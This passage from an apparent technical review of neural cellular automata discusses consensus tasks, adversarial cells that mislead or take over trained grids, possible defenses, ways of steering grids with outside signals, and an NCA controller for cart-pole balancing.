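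Singh's majority task is closer to the classical problem, because every cell starts with a vote. One of his measures requires all cells to agree on the correct vote, so unanimous agreement on the wrong vote doesn't count. His accuracy graphs, however, show the share of cells with the correct vote. His speed measure counts consensus as reached once 95 percent of the cells share a vote, so two cells in a ring of 50 can still have the other vote.

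Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no cellular automaton with two states per cell can solve the majority task for every starting arrangement. The proof does not rule out a perfect trained rule for Singh's cells, which each hold eight continuous numbers, though Singh cites it and takes it to mean that no single local rule can solve the task perfectly. Showing that a particular trained rule was perfect would still take a separate proof, because even a ring of 50 cells has $2^{50}$ possible starting votes, about a million billion, which is too many for any experiment to try.

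## Corrupting some cells and measuring what the rest do

The faulty bricks in the hardware tests only stopped sending signals. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo, Mordvintsev, Niklasson and colleagues tested a harsher fault. They replaced some cells of a trained grid with cells running a second rule, which they had trained to change the whole grid's behavior.

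### Damaged, silent, faulty and adversarial cells

Cells can go wrong in several ways, and a collective that tolerates one may not tolerate another.

| Cell | Rule it runs | What its neighbors read |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | The collective's rule | Erased or random values at first, then normal ones if it recovers |
| Silent | Any, since its output never arrives | Zeros, as if the cell were missing |
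| Randomly faulty | The collective's rule, with chance errors | Noisy or out-of-date values |
| Adversarial | A different rule, trained to change the collective's behavior | Values tuned for their effect |

Tolerance of damage varies between designs. *MetaLearnNCA* put circles of random noise into the grid that stores the program, each covering about 6.4 percent of its area. Accuracy on digits fell from 98.0 percent to 93.4 percent with one circle and 81.8 percent with two. *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) tested harsher damage by twice overwriting a patch half as wide and half as high as the grid. The attention model stayed stable without training for such damage, while a model built around a U-Net diverged.

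When no valid message arrives at one of a cellular brick's faces, Moreno and colleagues set the inputs for that face to 0 (apart from one constant), just as they do when no brick is attached. The rule was trained on hundreds of shapes, in which most bricks have some empty faces, so it had received such inputs fairly often. This probably helps to explain why the plane and the boat did so well with 15 percent of their bricks silent.

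*Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* reports a test of random faults in which cells updated with a probability of 0.75 during training and as little as 0.25 afterward. Grids that started from a learned rough sketch of the target lost very little quality. A comparison model without a sketch, whose cells had to determine their positions by exchanging signals, quickly diverged. Both models handled skipped updates poorly when every cell had updated at every step in training.

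Random faults also tend to cancel out. If ten faulty cells each push a shared quantity up or down by 1 at random, the combined push is typically about 3, the square root of ten. Ten adversarial cells can all push the same way, for a combined push of 10.

An attacker can also alter the input while every cell runs the correct rule. In *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata* (2020), small, optimized changes to a photograph led a trained grid to mark a large area as "pet" where there was no pet.

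### Training a rule against a frozen collective

The 2021 experiments build on *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), which left a trained network unchanged and searched for inputs that made it perform a different task. In a grid, adversarial cells take the place of those inputs.

1. Take a trained digit model and freeze its parameters.
2. Create a second network with the same architecture and random parameters.
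3. In each training run, assign about 10 percent of the living cells to the second network and leave the rest on the original rule.
4. Run the grid, score the result against a new target in which the label is always 8, and adjust only the second network.

In the notation used earlier, the grid follows

$$s_{i,t+1} = s_{i,t} + m_{i,t}\left[(1-a_i)\,f_\phi + a_i\,g_\psi\right](N(s_{i,t}))$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for an adversarial cell and 0 for an original one. Training changes $\psi$, the parameters of the new rule, and leaves $\phi$ alone.

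An adversarial cell can affect its neighbors only through the state values they read. But backpropagation also runs through the frozen rule, so the training procedure can calculate how a slight change in those values would alter a neighbor's next state, and then the states of that neighbor's neighbors. This makes the test demanding, since an attacker without a copy of the original rule would have much less information to work with.

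Training the adversarial rule took about 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original digit model had needed. Adversarial cells made up 10 percent of the cells in training, but far fewer were often enough to change a digit's label. Randazzo and colleagues show this happening with just 1 percent.

When 1 percent of cells are adversarial, the wrong label must spread mainly through original cells. A cell with eight living neighbors has a chance of $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8 percent, of having at least one adversarial neighbor. The other 92 percent of cells read only original neighbors, yet many still switched their label to 8. At a share of 10 percent, the chance of having an adversarial neighbor is 57 percent.

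The researchers also inserted adversarial cells at step 200 and removed them at step 400. Most digits then returned to the right label, so in those digits the wrong label had lasted only because the adversarial cells kept signaling. Some digits did not recover even though only the original rule was still running, so that rule must have been sustaining the wrong label itself. In those cases the wrong label is an unwanted attractor, or at least a very persistent state.

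These results come from animations of sample digits, without published success rates for the different shares of adversarial cells. They show that one cell in a hundred can be enough, but not how often it is. The researchers also placed the adversarial cells at random, and choosing their positions could make them much more effective. They compare this choice to influence maximization, the problem of finding the people in a social network who would spread an idea furthest. Finding the best set is often computationally intractable, but some candidates are obvious in digits with thin strokes. A cell in the middle of a 1 could control most of the signals between the two ends, much as a single silent brick can split the guitar.

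### Why the lizard was harder to change

The same method worked much less well on the lizard. Randazzo and colleagues tried two targets, a lizard without a tail and a red lizard.

For the first, each cell had a 10 percent chance of being adversarial, but the tail contained no adversarial cells, so signals from the body had to make its original cells die. In some of the six sample runs the tail disappeared, in others it only shrank, and in others the whole pattern became unstable. Training took many more steps than it did for the digits.

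With 10 percent adversarial cells, the attempt to turn the lizard red failed completely. With 20 to 30 percent, the pattern was unstable. The researchers raised the share until they found a rule that worked, at 60 percent, but even then the lizard became very unstable in runs longer than those used in training.

The success with 60 percent adversarial cells is also smaller than it looks, because those cells can color themselves red and change most of the picture without influencing the original cells. When the researchers hid the adversarial cells at step 500, a handful of the remaining cells were red. This proves some influence, but an original cell in this grid has almost five adversarial neighbors on average. In the digit experiment, a far smaller minority of adversarial cells changed cells they did not touch.

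Tests of this kind should therefore score only the original cells. The score is the share of original cells that give the adversarial label for digits, and the error over the original cells for pictures.

### Does readiness to change make cells easier to mislead?

Randazzo and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from how much the cells rely on distant signals. Digit cells must be able to change their labels at any time, because the digit may be swapped. If a 1 becomes a 7 and the lower strokes overlap exactly, cells in the lower stroke detect no change around them and must switch labels based only on signals from the top. Lizard cells never had to turn into anything else, so they may depend less on such signals. The researchers suspect that a growing model trained on many patterns would be easier to attack than one trained only on the lizard.

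The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

- The digit rule already produces the label 8 for some shapes, so the adversarial cells only have to trigger an existing response. The lizard rule had never produced a red lizard.
- A label can flip after a tiny change. If a cell's output is 0.55 for 3 and 0.45 for 8, moving each by slightly more than 0.05 changes its answer. Moving a color by 0.05 leaves it almost the same.
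- The losses measure different things. One scores labels inside a shape that never grows or dies, while the other scores color and the shape itself.
- Digits consist of thin strokes, where one cell can control much of the traffic. The lizard's body gives signals many ways around a bad cell.
- The digit model also has about three times as many parameters, and it learned its own filters.

Isolating the cause requires changing one of these at a time. Zuo and colleagues did this for repair, keeping the architecture, loss and training budget fixed and varying only the states used in training. Models trained with damage as well as a pool removed 85 percent of the error that damage added for the flower and 99 percent for the heart. Models trained with a pool alone removed almost none of it (−7 and 4 percent).

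A similar experiment could use two groups of ten digit-classifying models that differ only in whether the digit ever changes during a run. Both groups would train with a sample pool so that their labels last. New adversarial rules would then be trained against every model for the same number of steps and tested with adversarial cells making up 1 to 20 percent of the total. If the hypothesis is right, a given share of adversarial cells should mislead fewer original cells in the group whose digits never changed. The shapes, outputs and loss would be the same in both groups, so they could not explain the difference.

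Lizard patterns could also be used to test whether a rule is easier to corrupt when it has already learned the attacker's target. One group of models would learn only the green lizard. A second would learn green and red lizards, with the seed fixing the color for the whole run. A third would learn both and have to switch color partway through. If the second group proved as easy to turn red as the third, having learned the red lizard would be enough, and training to switch would add little. Switching models are feasible. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) describes one whose behavior changes when a goal signal enters its cells, even if only some of them receive it.

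There is some evidence that readiness to change does not make a grid fragile in general. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained its models with noise, damage and swapped targets, so they also had to change their answers. Random noise at test time improved their performance on every benchmark. If readiness to change is a weakness, it probably makes a grid vulnerable to consistent, misleading signals rather than to disturbance in general.

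### Adversarial cells that spread

In the 2021 work, the adversarial cells stayed where the experimenters put them. *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues, 2022) let adversarial cells grow, so that a few could replace all the others.

Their model has two types of cell, each with its own rule and alpha channel. A cell can be mature in only one channel, and new cells of a type can grow only next to mature cells of that type. An unoccupied cell that borders both types updates by the average of the two rules. If the two rules are identical, the system behaves like an ordinary NCA.

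Two further restrictions make the attack harder. Cells perceive only the sum of the two alphas, so they cannot directly tell which type a neighbor is. Of the two alphas, each rule can change only its own, so an adversarial cell can't delete an original cell by setting that cell's alpha to zero. It has to alter the shared color and hidden channels so that the original rule lowers its own alpha, which the researchers liken to apoptosis, the programmed death of living cells.

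With a loss that only compared the picture with the target, the adversarial cells never took over. Cavuoti and colleagues therefore added a penalty for surviving original cells:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda N_{\text{old}}$$

Here $N_{\text{old}}$ stands for the number of original cells, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (A count does not change smoothly, so in practice they added up the original type's alpha values.) This caused a new problem. Just after the injection almost all cells are original, so the penalty is large and training favors fast replacement over a good picture. Measuring the loss only much later might have produced a rule that destroys the picture and then rebuilds it. Their final version adds up both terms over a range of steps and lets their weights vary with the step *n*:

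$$L = \sum_{n=n_{\text{start}}}^{n_{\text{end}}} \left[\lambda_1(n)\,L_{\text{target}}(n) + \lambda_2(n)\,N_{\text{old}}(n)\right]$$

They trained adversarial rules to turn the green lizard red, to remove its tail, and to turn a bug into a butterfly. In each case, they placed a two-by-two square of adversarial cells at a random position in the pattern at step 60, and these took over the whole organism. Four cells would be 0.8 percent of a lizard with 500 living cells.

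This is consistent with the earlier failure to turn a lizard red with 10 percent adversarial cells. The original cells had to survive and change color there, whereas here they die, and new cells that follow a rule trained to be red form the red lizard. The result shows how easily the original cells can be made to die, but not that their rule can be made to produce a different picture.

Rules trained with the adversarial cells grouped in a small square also worked when the experimenters scattered those cells over the pattern. Training with scattered cells was much easier, but the resulting rules did not work from a square. An attack tested only with scattered cells may therefore fail when the adversarial cells are all in one place.

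### Adversarial cells that rescue a pattern

Adversarial cells are named for how their rule was trained, and they can improve a pattern. Cavuoti and colleagues also took three growth-only models whose patterns decay and trained adversarial cells to take over and keep the picture intact, again injecting them at step 60.

| Pattern | Decay without intervention | Steps available | Start that worked |
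|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Begins at about step 200 | 140 | A 3×3 square |
| Butterfly | Vanishes at about step 120 | 60 | 3% of the cells |
| Firework | Explodes at about step 140 | 80 | About 50% of the cells |

The researchers suggest that a slower decay allows a smaller injection. The lizard fits this explanation, but the firework gave the adversarial cells more time than the butterfly did and still needed about 17 times the share of them. The type of decay seems to matter more between those two. The butterfly disappears and leaves its space free, and the adversarial cells took over just as it vanished. The firework's cells multiply, so the adversarial cells have to replace a growing number of them. These explanations are tentative because there are only three patterns, and they differ in shape as well as decay.

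### How different does an adversarial cell have to be?

An adversarial rule trained from scratch usually ends up with very different parameters from the original. Cavuoti and colleagues wanted to know whether a small change would do. They wrote the new parameters as the old ones plus a change $\Delta w$, and penalized its size:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_1 N_{\text{old}} + \lambda_2 \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

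They trained the automata to turn a green lizard red, starting from either the original parameters or random ones, with and without the penalty. Every version reached the same low loss, at which the pictures looked the same. Besides the size of the change, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of parameters are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

With the penalty, training found adversarial rules close to the original even when it started from random parameters. The change was larger when fewer cells were adversarial at the start. This would be expected if a small group has to send stronger signals to spread, but the measurements don't test that explanation. They also don't establish the smallest change that would work, since training with a different penalty weight or a better search method might find a closer rule.

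A small change to a rule can have a large effect without chaos, because the changed rule acts again at every update. If it lowers some value by 0.005 more than the original rule does each time, the difference after 100 updates is 0.5, unless the other cells correct it. Cavuoti and colleagues relate the power of small changes to chaos, but Kvalsund and Stovold found no chaos in their three settled geckos.

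Small changes also make corrupted cells harder to spot. An engineer with access to every cell could find any difference by comparing its parameters with a reference copy, but the cells themselves don't have that access.

### Defenses

Lemke and colleagues found 396 relevant publications on NCAs up to the end of August 2026. Very few deal with defense. There seems to be no published experiment that trains an NCA against adversarial cells and then attacks it with newly trained ones, and the closest work addresses easier problems.

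Singh trained a rule to cope with scrambled messages. He used the same fixed scrambling in training and testing and varied only its strength, so the experiment does not show how the rule would handle a different scrambling. All the cells also ran the same rule, and nobody had optimized their messages to mislead. The natural next step would be to train with several adversarial rules in the grid.

An identity channel like Stovold's could help cells recognize outsiders, but he did not test it against adversarial cells. Because the update rule can write to the channel, an adversarial rule could learn to output the same value as the other cells. A reliable marker would have to be one that adversarial cells cannot copy.

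Engineers have also designed agreement rules by hand for networks with malicious members. The agents in *Community Consensus* (2023) do not know which of the others are malicious or what values these will send, and the malicious ones may coordinate. Each agent sorts its neighbors' values, which can help limit the effect of extreme ones. The median is a simple example of this. If seven neighbors hold 1 and one holds 100, their average is about 13, but their median is 1.

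Standard NCA perception has no such protection, because it adds up weighted values. If the cell to the right holds 100 in some channel and the other neighbors hold values between 0 and 1, the horizontal Sobel filter gives about 200, whereas ordinary neighbors could produce 4 at most. Limiting the values a cell can read, or using medians, would remove this weakness. But it would not stop an adversarial cell that keeps its values within the normal range, and it would do little in a thin stroke, where a cell may have just two living neighbors and one of them may be adversarial. *Community Consensus* likewise makes its guarantees only for groups with enough connections.

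*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) traces research on error-correcting cellular automata back to von Neumann's work of 1956. The first studies treated errors as random, so their methods are more relevant to cells that fail at random than to a rule trained to find weak points in neighboring cells.

Another approach is to let both sides learn. In *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), several neural networks compete for territory on one grid, and each cell has separate channels for attack, defense and hidden information. When more than one network tries to change a cell, its new state is a blend weighted by their strengths. However, these networks compete only for space and have no task to protect, such as labeling a digit.

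A builder could train the digit collective and an adversarial rule in alternation, freezing one while training the other against it. The collective might learn to resist only the adversarial rules used in training, so the final test would need new ones, trained from several random starts against the finished collective. The test should also use different target labels and place the adversarial cells at both chosen and random positions.

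Any such defense might also keep the collective from relabeling a digit that has changed. When a 1 becomes a 7, a few cells at the top have to change the label of all the cells below, and an adversarial cell at the top could send exactly the same signals. A cell in the lower stroke can't distinguish the two cases from the signals alone. A rule that ignores small groups would resist the attack but might leave the 7 labeled as a 1. A test of a defended collective should therefore report both how many original cells an attack misleads and how many digits the collective still relabels correctly after a swap.

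## Steering a collective with signals from outside

Outside signals can also be useful for changing a collective's behavior without training a new rule each time, for example to make a fully grown lizard pattern change color or a moving pattern turn left. Researchers have tried changing the state of every cell, training rules to respond to a signal, storing instructions in the cells, adjusting the shared rule slightly, and letting a separate controller disturb the grid.

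### Changing every cell at every step

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* also describes an attack that needs no corrupted cells. Randazzo and colleagues froze the trained lizard's rule and trained only a symmetric 16×16 matrix *A*, which multiplies the 16 numbers in every living cell at every step. Because of its symmetry, *A* has 136 independent numbers, compared with 8,336 parameters in the standard rule.

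Such a matrix can weaken or strengthen any combination of channels. In the simplest case, it multiplies one channel by 0.9 at each step. If nothing opposes the change, about 0.5 percent of the original value ($0.9^{50}$) is left after 50 steps. Subtracting a constant would not work as well, because the value would pass zero and keep falling.

In a real grid, the update rule does oppose the change. Suppose it closes 20 percent of the gap between the channel's value *x* and 1 at each step, before the matrix removes its 10 percent. The value then settles where

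$$x = 0.9\,[x + 0.2(1 - x)]$$

which is at about 0.64. If the matrix stops, the rule brings the channel back to 1.

The lizard behaved similarly. The researchers trained matrices for six targets: a lizard without a tail, a red one, a blue one, and versions without various limbs or the head. The tail disappeared when they applied the matrix, grew back when they stopped at step 500, and disappeared again when they resumed. The method also produced the red lizard, which 10 percent adversarial cells had failed to do. The headless lizard was the least successful because it also lost details elsewhere, such as the white coloring on its back. Randazzo and colleagues suspect that the matrix suppressed a hidden structure that the head and the white areas share. These results come from videos, without error measurements or success rates.

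The strength of a matrix is adjustable. Any symmetric matrix can take the form $A = Q\Lambda Q^\top$, where each column of *Q* is a fixed mixture of channels and $\Lambda$ lists the factor by which *A* multiplies each mixture. A factor of 1 changes nothing, so the actual change is $D = \Lambda - I$, where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. Scaling this change by a strength *k* gives

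$$A_k = Q(kD + I)Q^\top = kQ\Lambda Q^\top + (1-k)QQ^\top = kA + (1-k)I$$

because $QQ^\top = I$. For the channel with a factor of 0.9, a strength of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.95, which leaves 7.7 percent after 50 steps. A strength of −1 gives a factor of 1.1, which would multiply the value by 117 if the program did not limit all values to between −3 and 3.

As the researchers lowered *k* from 1 to 0, the tail became more complete. Slightly negative values produced a lizard with a longer tail than normal, and more negative values made the pattern grow indefinitely. One likely reason for this asymmetry is that a weakened channel stops at zero, while a strengthened one keeps growing until it reaches its limit.

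They also combined two separately trained matrices:

$$k_A A + k_B B + (1 - k_A - k_B)I$$

When the matrix for removing the tail and the matrix for removing a leg were both applied at strength 1, they produced almost the desired lizard, but it drifted vertically across the grid. It also drifted when the two strengths added up to 1. The formula adds the two changes cleanly only if both matrices act on the same mixtures of channels, and separately trained matrices generally don't.

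### Rules trained to respond

The lizard rule was trained without such a matrix. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi instead trained a rule together with an encoder, a small network that turns a chosen goal into a list of numbers. The program adds this list to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. With ten emojis as goals, the grid could change any emoji into any other. With five goals (stay, up, down, left and right), it moved a salamander one cell every eight steps. Training used a 64-by-64 grid, but a person could then steer the salamander around a 192-by-192 grid for thousands of steps.

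Sudhakaran and colleagues trained the salamander with every cell updating at every step, and then lowered the update rate. At 75 percent, it still moved and kept its rough shape. At 25 to 50 percent, it moved only slightly in the right direction and partly lost its shape. They conclude that guidance works even when only some of the cells receive the goal, but the experiment skipped updates at random, so hardly any cell went without one for long. Even at a rate of 25 percent, the chance of a cell missing 16 updates in a row is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1 percent. A direct test would permanently withhold the goal from a fixed set of cells and let all cells update normally.

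A constant signal can also determine what grows. Sakour (2025), in *Conditional Morphogenesis*, gave every cell the desired digit as an extra input at every step. One rule with 10,048 parameters then grew all ten digits from the same seed, and a separate image classifier recognized 96.3 percent of 1,000 grown digits. The classifier misclassified about 30 percent of the 1s as 8s, which Sakour attributes to sideways overgrowth. If each digit made up a tenth of the sample, this error accounts for about 3 of the 3.7 percentage points of error.

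In the examples shown, Sakour's digits also regrew almost perfectly after losing half of their active pixels, although training had included no damage. The constant signal probably helps, because the cells doing the repair still receive the digit's identity.

In *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, Stovold (2023) added a channel that the rule can read but not change. To send a signal, he set this channel to 1 in one cell of a finished pattern for a single step. During training, he changed the target color at the same moment, so the whole pattern had to change color too.

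An early model turned from green to red and back to green, and then stopped responding to signals. Stovold concluded that the second green pattern only looked like the first. Sending several signals to the same pattern during training solved the problem, and in informal tests the color kept switching for up to 28 signals. Stovold also varied the signal's position within a small region during training. Signals just outside this region generally took longer to work, and signals too far away had no effect.

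### Instructions stored in the cells

When a signal lasts only one step, something in the grid has to preserve the new instruction. To investigate what this might be, Stovold wrote a code into four channels of the seed cell. A single rule learned to grow 16 gecko variants, one for each combination of legs, depending on the code. He then cut legs off geckos that had started with the code for all four. They repaired the damage within 40 to 50 steps, but often grew into a different variant. The cells had evidently been relying on the existing shape to determine what to build, so cutting off legs also damaged the instruction.

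Another of his models grew hearts and geckos in three colors from such codes. It was trained only to grow them, and after 200 steps the patterns tended to fall apart, sprout other figures or turn into them.

Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2024), in *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata*, wrote a code for the texture into every cell at the start. One, two or three of these "genome channels" let a single rule produce 2, 4 or 8 textures. The rule can and does overwrite the code after the first step. In a model trained on two textures that differed only in their blue dots, the channel kept roughly its original values until about step 60. By step 500, low values marked the locations of the blue dots, so the channel had changed from labeling the whole texture to describing local details.

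Most of the models stayed stable for about 6,000 steps, after which one of the textures began to develop patches of another. Smaller networks failed sooner:

| Parameters of the 8-texture rule | Time to repair a damaged texture | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 180 steps | Typically about 6,000 steps |
| 4,270 | 420 steps | Typically about 6,000 steps |
| 3,300 | 700 steps, imperfectly | About 1,000 steps |
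| 1,500 | Not trained for repair | About 500 steps |

Codes between two trained codes often produced sensible blends. For example, a value of 0.5 in one channel could produce a mixture of moss and wood. Setting several channels to intermediate values made the result less stable and harder to predict. The models also reproduced the style of large regular patterns such as grids but not their overall layout, although a different loss improved the layout.

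In *EngramNCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) tried to protect the instruction by hiding it from neighboring cells. Eight of each cell's 16 channels hold "genes" that its neighbors cannot read. At the start, only the seed cell contains a gene code. A first network learns to grow simple shapes according to this code but cannot change it. The researchers then freeze that network and train a second one that can change only the genes. The second network can activate different shapes in different places by passing genes to other cells and modifying them.

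In one experiment, the simple shapes were parts of a lizard. A seed with the code for the torso grew a torso, and the second network then made the surrounding cells grow the legs, tail and head. The lizard kept its shape even after the researchers switched off the second network. But it did not grow properly from a seed that the second network had not trained with. Training the same two networks to grow both a lizard and a butterfly made the lizard worse.

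In preliminary tests with an image of a lizard, making four of the 12 hidden channels private had no clear effect on learning. Making more than four private worsened both the image and its recovery from damage, since fewer channels were left for communication.

### Small changes to the shared rule

Hartl and colleagues changed the rule that all cells share instead of the cells' states. They froze a trained rule and added a small adjustment to the weights *W* of each layer:

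$$W' = W + \beta\, a\, b^\top$$

Here *a* is a list with one number for each output of the layer, *b* is a list with one number for each input, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The first layer has 96 inputs and 96 outputs, so 192 numbers adjust all of its 9,216 weights. The second has 96 inputs and 32 outputs, which adds another 128. The total is 320 trained numbers, or 2.6 percent of the size of the full rule.

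They trained one such adjustment for width and one for height, using a single picture of a blue fish at 25 combinations of width and height. The strength of each adjustment depends on the logarithm of the desired change in size, so doubling and halving the width require equal and opposite strengths. The two adjustments also acted as "regulatory handles" for other pictures. Without further training, they resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher, including to sizes outside the training range, and mostly preserved the details.

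The handles transfer because the rules for these pictures are closely related. Hartl and colleagues first trained a common base on 120 emojis, then adjusted it separately for each picture. They don't expect a handle to work on an independently trained rule, which might use its hidden channels in a different order.

They also searched for handles among about 25,000 picture-specific adjustments to the same base. They took the average adjustment for emojis with black outlines and subtracted the average for all other emojis, which gave a handle that adds outlines. This handle also made the pictures smaller, because the outlined emojis were smaller on average. Two other handles changed width and height but also affected brightness. Another split a picture into two similar halves.

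An adjustment that controls self-repair would be more valuable, but the researchers' two attempts failed. In the first, adding an adjustment to a rule that could not repair itself made little difference. In the second, they trained two rules for the same picture, only one of them with damage during training, and added the difference between the two to the rule for another picture, which left that rule largely dysfunctional. These results suggest that self-repair is harder to transfer than size, though two failures do not rule out such an adjustment.

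Builders can also change the filters through which cells perceive their neighbors. *One-Shot Generative Design for Disordered Metamaterials via Self-Organizing Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) adjusts these filters to control the orientation and scale of a material's fine structure without retraining the model, much as rotating the filters of the 2020 model rotated its pattern.

### A separate controller that nudges the grid

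All of these methods need access to the cells' hidden channels, inputs or rule. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained a separate controller, called CARL, to steer a grid by changing only its visible state. The grid runs Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life whose rule is a fixed formula and not a trained network. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the cell adds up its neighborhood using ring-shaped weights, and the sum *u* determines its growth:

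$$\varphi(u) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The cell then changes by a tenth of this value. If the sum equals the preferred value $\mu$, the cell gains 0.1. If the sum is off by $2\sigma$, the cell loses about 0.07.

Some Lenia rules support solitons, compact patterns that persist and often move. These patterns can be very sensitive to disturbance. Cvjetko and colleagues placed patches of random values next to a soliton called the orbium. Depending on the values, the orbium turned, dissolved, spread over the whole grid or became a different stable soliton.

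CARL has about 800,000 parameters and sees the last four states of the whole grid. At each step, it can do nothing, or raise or lower the values in a small disc by 0.3. In the first experiment, the disc covered about 80 of the grid's 4,096 cells, or 2 percent. CARL learned by trial and error to keep the grid's total mass *M*, the sum of all its values, near a target $\tau$. Its reward was

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{|M-\tau|}{N}} - c$$

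where *N* is the number of cells and *c* is a cost that applies only when CARL intervenes. With a cost of 0.1, an intervention is as expensive as one step with the mass off by 41. The cheapest solution is therefore to build a pattern that keeps its own mass constant.

CARL often created solitons, especially for target masses of 100 to 150, and did so more often than any of the simpler strategies. Some of those strategies had access to the total mass but were not trained to choose where to add or remove it. A grid counted as containing a soliton only if it kept a compact pattern for 5,000 steps after CARL stopped.

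A second controller learned to steer 24 solitons in directions from two opposite quarters of the compass. The researchers tested it on 24 other solitons and on the remaining directions. The table gives the average agreement between the actual and desired directions, where 1 means they match and 0 means they are at right angles.

| | Trained directions | New directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained solitons | 0.91 | 0.81 |
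| New solitons | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of 24 degrees would give 0.91, and an error of 41 degrees would give 0.76. The averages include the time the solitons took to turn, so their final course may have been closer to the target. Steering transferred almost fully to new solitons but less well to new directions.

A person could also use the controller to guide a soliton through a maze by changing the desired direction along the way. Hitting a wall sometimes made the soliton disintegrate or explode. When interventions carried a high penalty, the controller acted too rarely to maintain the soliton's shape, and it generally could not restore a soliton that had lost its shape.

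### What makes redirection possible

Whether a change lasts after the signal stops depends on the grid's stable states. The tailless lizard was not an attractor of the frozen rule, so the matrix had to keep acting on it. A brief signal was enough in the other two cases, because Stovold's training had made both colors stable and a Lenia soliton can keep moving in its new direction.

A constant signal can hold a grid in a state that would not last on its own, as it did with the red lizard. It is harder to establish how far such a signal can move a rule's behavior from what it was trained to do, but Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) provide some measurements in *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*. Their grid marks organs in medical scans, and every cell receives a "task vector", a list of numbers that specifies which organ to mark. To make the grid mark a new organ, they left the rule unchanged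 and used a genetic algorithm to search for a new vector, which took 26 minutes and a single annotated scan.

The grid's Dice score averaged 84.5 percent for the 15 structures used in training and 60.4 percent for six new ones. This score is twice the area shared by the marked and correct regions, divided by the sum of the two areas. The grid did better on new structures that resembled trained ones. It scored 73 percent on the lower lobe of the left lung, after training on its counterpart on the right, but only about 50 percent on the stomach and bladder. The grid also received a starting position along with the vector, and without the position the average for new structures fell to 7 percent.

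Training a collective to repair itself may make it harder to redirect permanently, since a rule that restores a lost tail also undoes a deliberate change. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that this is part of why none of their changes persisted. To test this, they could train new matrices for growth-only, pool-trained and damage-trained lizards, stop applying them at step 500, and count how many lizards keep the new shape, with undisturbed copies as controls.

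## Controlling robot bodies with one shared rule

When a grid of cells controls a machine, sensor readings enter at some cells, the values of other cells determine an action, and training uses a reward based on the action's results. The action also changes the next readings, so mistakes can build up. A damaged lizard picture can take hundreds of steps to settle, but a robot may fall over in that time.

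### Balancing a pole

In *Towards Self-Organized Control* (2021), Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues trained an NCA on the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). A pole stands on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right at every time step. A run ends when the pole falls or the cart hits a wall. The controller receives the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

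The grid is 32 by 32 cells, and each cell holds six numbers. One number carries information, two mark the input and output cells, and three are hidden channels. Eight input cells form a ring, with two cells for each reading, and two output cells near the center stand for "left" and "right". The readings aren't labeled, so the update rule has to tell them apart by where they enter or by their values. The rule has only 1,854 parameters.

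1. The program writes the current readings into the input cells, which the update rule cannot change.
2. The grid runs for 50 to 60 steps at an update rate of 0.5.
3. The program compares the two output cells and pushes the cart in the direction with the higher value.
4. The simulator moves the cart and pole, and the grid continues from its present state with the new readings.

There is no target picture here, and nobody knows the right push for every situation. The researchers therefore used Q-learning, in which each output estimates the total future reward that follows from an action. If action *a* on readings *o* earns the reward *r* and leads to new readings *o′*, the target for that output is

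$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The loss is the squared difference between *y* and the output. The reward is $\cos^2(\pi x/2L)$ for a cart at distance *x* from the center of a track that extends *L* to each side. This gives 1 at the center, 0.5 halfway to the wall and 0 at the wall. Ending the run costs 100.

Training used two sample pools, one of grids and one of cart-pole situations, to cover long runs of both. The program overwrote a circle of cells with random values in half of the grids and added noise to every update.

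Training on this task alone failed because the outputs stayed constant whatever the inputs were. Variengien and colleagues think the corrections faded as backpropagation carried them through many updates. They solved the problem by first training both outputs to give the average of the inputs, which forced the cells to pass information from the ring to the center.

### Noise, damage and missing readings

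The table gives the average number of time steps before a run ended, over 100 runs of one trained model, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | No damage | Damage just after new readings | Damage at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 13,273 (11,905) | 2,598 (2,241) | 392 (283) |
| Noisy updates | 1,296 (899) | 740 (473) | 346 (214) |

At about 55 grid steps each, 13,273 decisions take roughly 730,000 steps, far more than the 4,096 in the longest tests of the flower and heart patterns. The controller still failed eventually. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average, as would be expected if every decision carried the same risk of failure, about 1 in 13,000.

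The timing of damage mattered more than its frequency. Damage just after new readings leaves the grid at least 50 steps to recover before the program reads the outputs, whereas damage at any step can happen just before the program does so. The second kind came once every four decisions instead of every two, but it cut the balancing time to less than a sixth of that with the first kind. Training had included only the first kind, which probably explains part of the difference.

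Noise did a lot of harm because the two outputs are usually very close. Pushing left and then right is nearly as good as pushing right and then left, so the noise was often as large as the difference between the two values. This made many pushes nearly random, yet the pole stayed up for almost 1,300 steps on average.

The researchers also replaced single input cells with ordinary ones while noise and damage continued. Under the same noise and damage, the controller lasted 740 steps with all its input cells, 925 without one of the two cells for the pole's angle, and 54 without the other. The first of those two cells was apparently not needed. Entering each reading twice therefore gave little protection, because the rule relied mainly on one copy. Training never removed an input, so it did not favor using both copies.

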